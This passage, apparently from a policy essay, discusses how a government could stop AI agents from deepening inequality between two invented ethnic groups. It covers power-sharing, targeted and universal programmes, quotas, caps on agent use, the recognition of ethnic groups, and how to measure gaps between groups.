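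Greens on such an advisory council could object before the government bought a land registry that misread their language. They could also explain decisions to other Greens, which would make it easier to see when a decision was fair. But the evidence on exclusion concerns the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army. A seat on the council would not count as central power in those data, and Greens would probably not regard it as power either. *Policies towards horizontal inequalities* warns that rulers can defeat a power-sharing rule by giving some groups only minor posts.

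Seats would therefore help most if the body could block or delay government purchases and Greens also had ministers. Fixed shares carry the danger Lebanon faced when it kept the same ratio of seats as its population changed, so the law should require a regular review of the shares.

### Everyone, or the people who are behind?

Universal programmes cause less resentment than targeted ones, but they do not seem to be enough on their own. UNDP's *Can horizontal inequalities be overcome?* reports that programmes open to everyone in Brazil, Peru and Bolivia narrowed the gaps between groups in health and education, but not in economic opportunities or incomes. UNDP concludes that countries need both universal and targeted policies.

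For AI, the combination could be fairly simple. Everyone would get the same basic service, and the government would spend extra money wherever it worked badly. That money might pay for better models for some languages, electricity for some districts, or people in village offices to help first-time users. None of this requires an official to decide whether a particular person is Green.

*Policies towards horizontal inequalities* gives the rule of thumb that targeting by region works reasonably well if more than half of the poorer group lives in the region and less than half of the richer group does. Even then it misses many people, such as the more than 30 per cent of Ghana's northern groups who live in the south.

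Quotas are harder to avoid for goods that are limited in number, such as well-paid jobs directing AI systems. The best time to introduce them is probably during an economic boom. In Malaysia, many ethnic Chinese accepted the New Economic Policy while the economy was growing fast, but resentment rose sharply after a recession in the mid-1980s and nearly led to more riots. If AI brings fast growth, a government could give Greens most of the new posts without dismissing any Blues.

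### Raising the floor or lowering the ceiling

A government could also try to limit how powerful the Blues' agents are or how many they can run. *Agentic Inequality* cautions that such limits could slow innovation, and that forcing companies to share computing power could take it away from projects that benefit everyone.

In the invented country, if the government stopped AI from raising anyone's income, the Greens' odds of rebelling would stay at 1.00. If it allowed the boom and paid the 20 per cent dividend, their odds would be 1.29 counting only the income gap, or 0.94 if growth also had its full effect in restraining rebellion. So a ban looks safer than the dividend only to someone who doubts that growth would restrain rebellion. If AI raised both groups' incomes in the same proportion, the Greens' odds would be 1.00 counting only the gap, and lower if growth helped. The model leaves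 out the medical discoveries and cheaper services that both groups would miss under a ban.

Caps make more sense in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. A court could limit how many documents each side may file, so that a landlord with a thousand agents couldn't overwhelm a tenant with paperwork. Many countries limit election spending for a similar reason. People could still use as many agents as they like for research or running a business.

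Short delays can also be worthwhile when the government controls the timing. The government could keep accepting paper land claims until the online registry worked equally well in both languages. This would slightly inconvenience Blues for a few months but keep Green families from losing their farms to translation errors. Waiting for perfect evidence has drawbacks too, because a technology is hardest to change once people depend on it, as *Agentic Inequality* points out.

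### Does counting people by group harden the division?

Lieberman and Singh (2012) argue that ethnic categories in official institutions make violence more likely. They draw on social identity theory, which grew out of Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. Those experiments suggested that even a meaningless label can make people favour their own group, so a label that decides who gets a job should have a stronger effect.

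Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii studied the violent conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2012, and Oxford University Press' *Why recognizing different ethnic groups is good for peace* (2020) summarises their results. About 40 per cent of the peace agreements and constitutions that followed explicitly recognised ethnic groups. On average, the countries that recognised them had less violence afterwards, stronger economies and more inclusive politics. The benefit appeared where the leader came from the largest group, but recognition made no clear difference under leaders from minority groups.

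Burundi and Rwanda took opposite approaches to recognising ethnic groups. Burundi's 2005 constitution set ethnic quotas, and ethnicity then mattered less in its political coalitions. Rwanda's 2003 constitution tried to eradicate ethnic divisions, but deep mistrust remains. Neither this comparison nor King and Samii's proves much about cause, since governments willing to recognise a rival group may already be more willing to compromise. The countries King and Samii studied had also just been at war, so people there hardly needed official categories to know who belonged to which group.

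For AI, the sensible compromise is to collect statistics by group but avoid allocating benefits by group where another method would work. Any group entitlement should have an end date. Some countries need to be careful even about collecting the statistics, because records of who belongs to which group can be used to target people. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks used the ethnic labels on identity cards to choose their victims. Anonymous surveys can measure a gap between groups without creating a list of each group's members.

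### What a government should measure

Average income alone would reveal an AI gap late, and it could hide which members of a group have fallen behind. The government needs to open up senior jobs if only the Green elite falls behind the Blue elite, but provide basic services if the poorest Greens fall behind. *Policies towards horizontal inequalities* therefore recommends comparing groups at several income levels.

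Data on the use and performance of AI agents would give earlier signs. *Agentic Inequality* suggests tracking how many people use agents by income and place, how far free agents lag behind premium ones on the same tasks, and how agents of different quality perform against each other. A government worried about conflict should also break these measures down by language and ethnic group. It should track mistakes in automated public decisions, such as wrongly rejected land claims, and how often people from each group win an appeal.

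Political representation is easier to measure. A group's score is its share of posts divided by its share of the population, so a score of 1 means the two match. Greens with 20 per cent of the population and 5 per cent of the posts in AI agencies, the civil service or the army would score 0.25. A sudden fall is more worrying than a low but steady score, because groups that have recently lost power are especially likely to rebel. Surveys should also ask whether people think the government treats their group fairly, since people may resent gaps that don't appear in the other figures or be unaware of gaps that do.

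Many governments don't collect such data. Nigerian surveys have left out ethnicity because the subject is so sensitive. Language can stand in for ethnicity in some countries, and did so fairly accurately in Indonesia. Region can also be used where groups live apart. A census can itself cause a dispute. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares Bosnia with Northern Ireland and finds support for the idea that groups dispute the count when the constitution assigns power to them by name. Independent statisticians and regular sample surveys would make each count less contested.

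The quickest test might be to repeat Anthropic's experiment. Officials could send agents to negotiate the same rent or apply for the same permit, first in the Blues' language and then in the Greens', and publish any difference in the results. This would take a few weeks, while a census might not show the effect on incomes for ten years.
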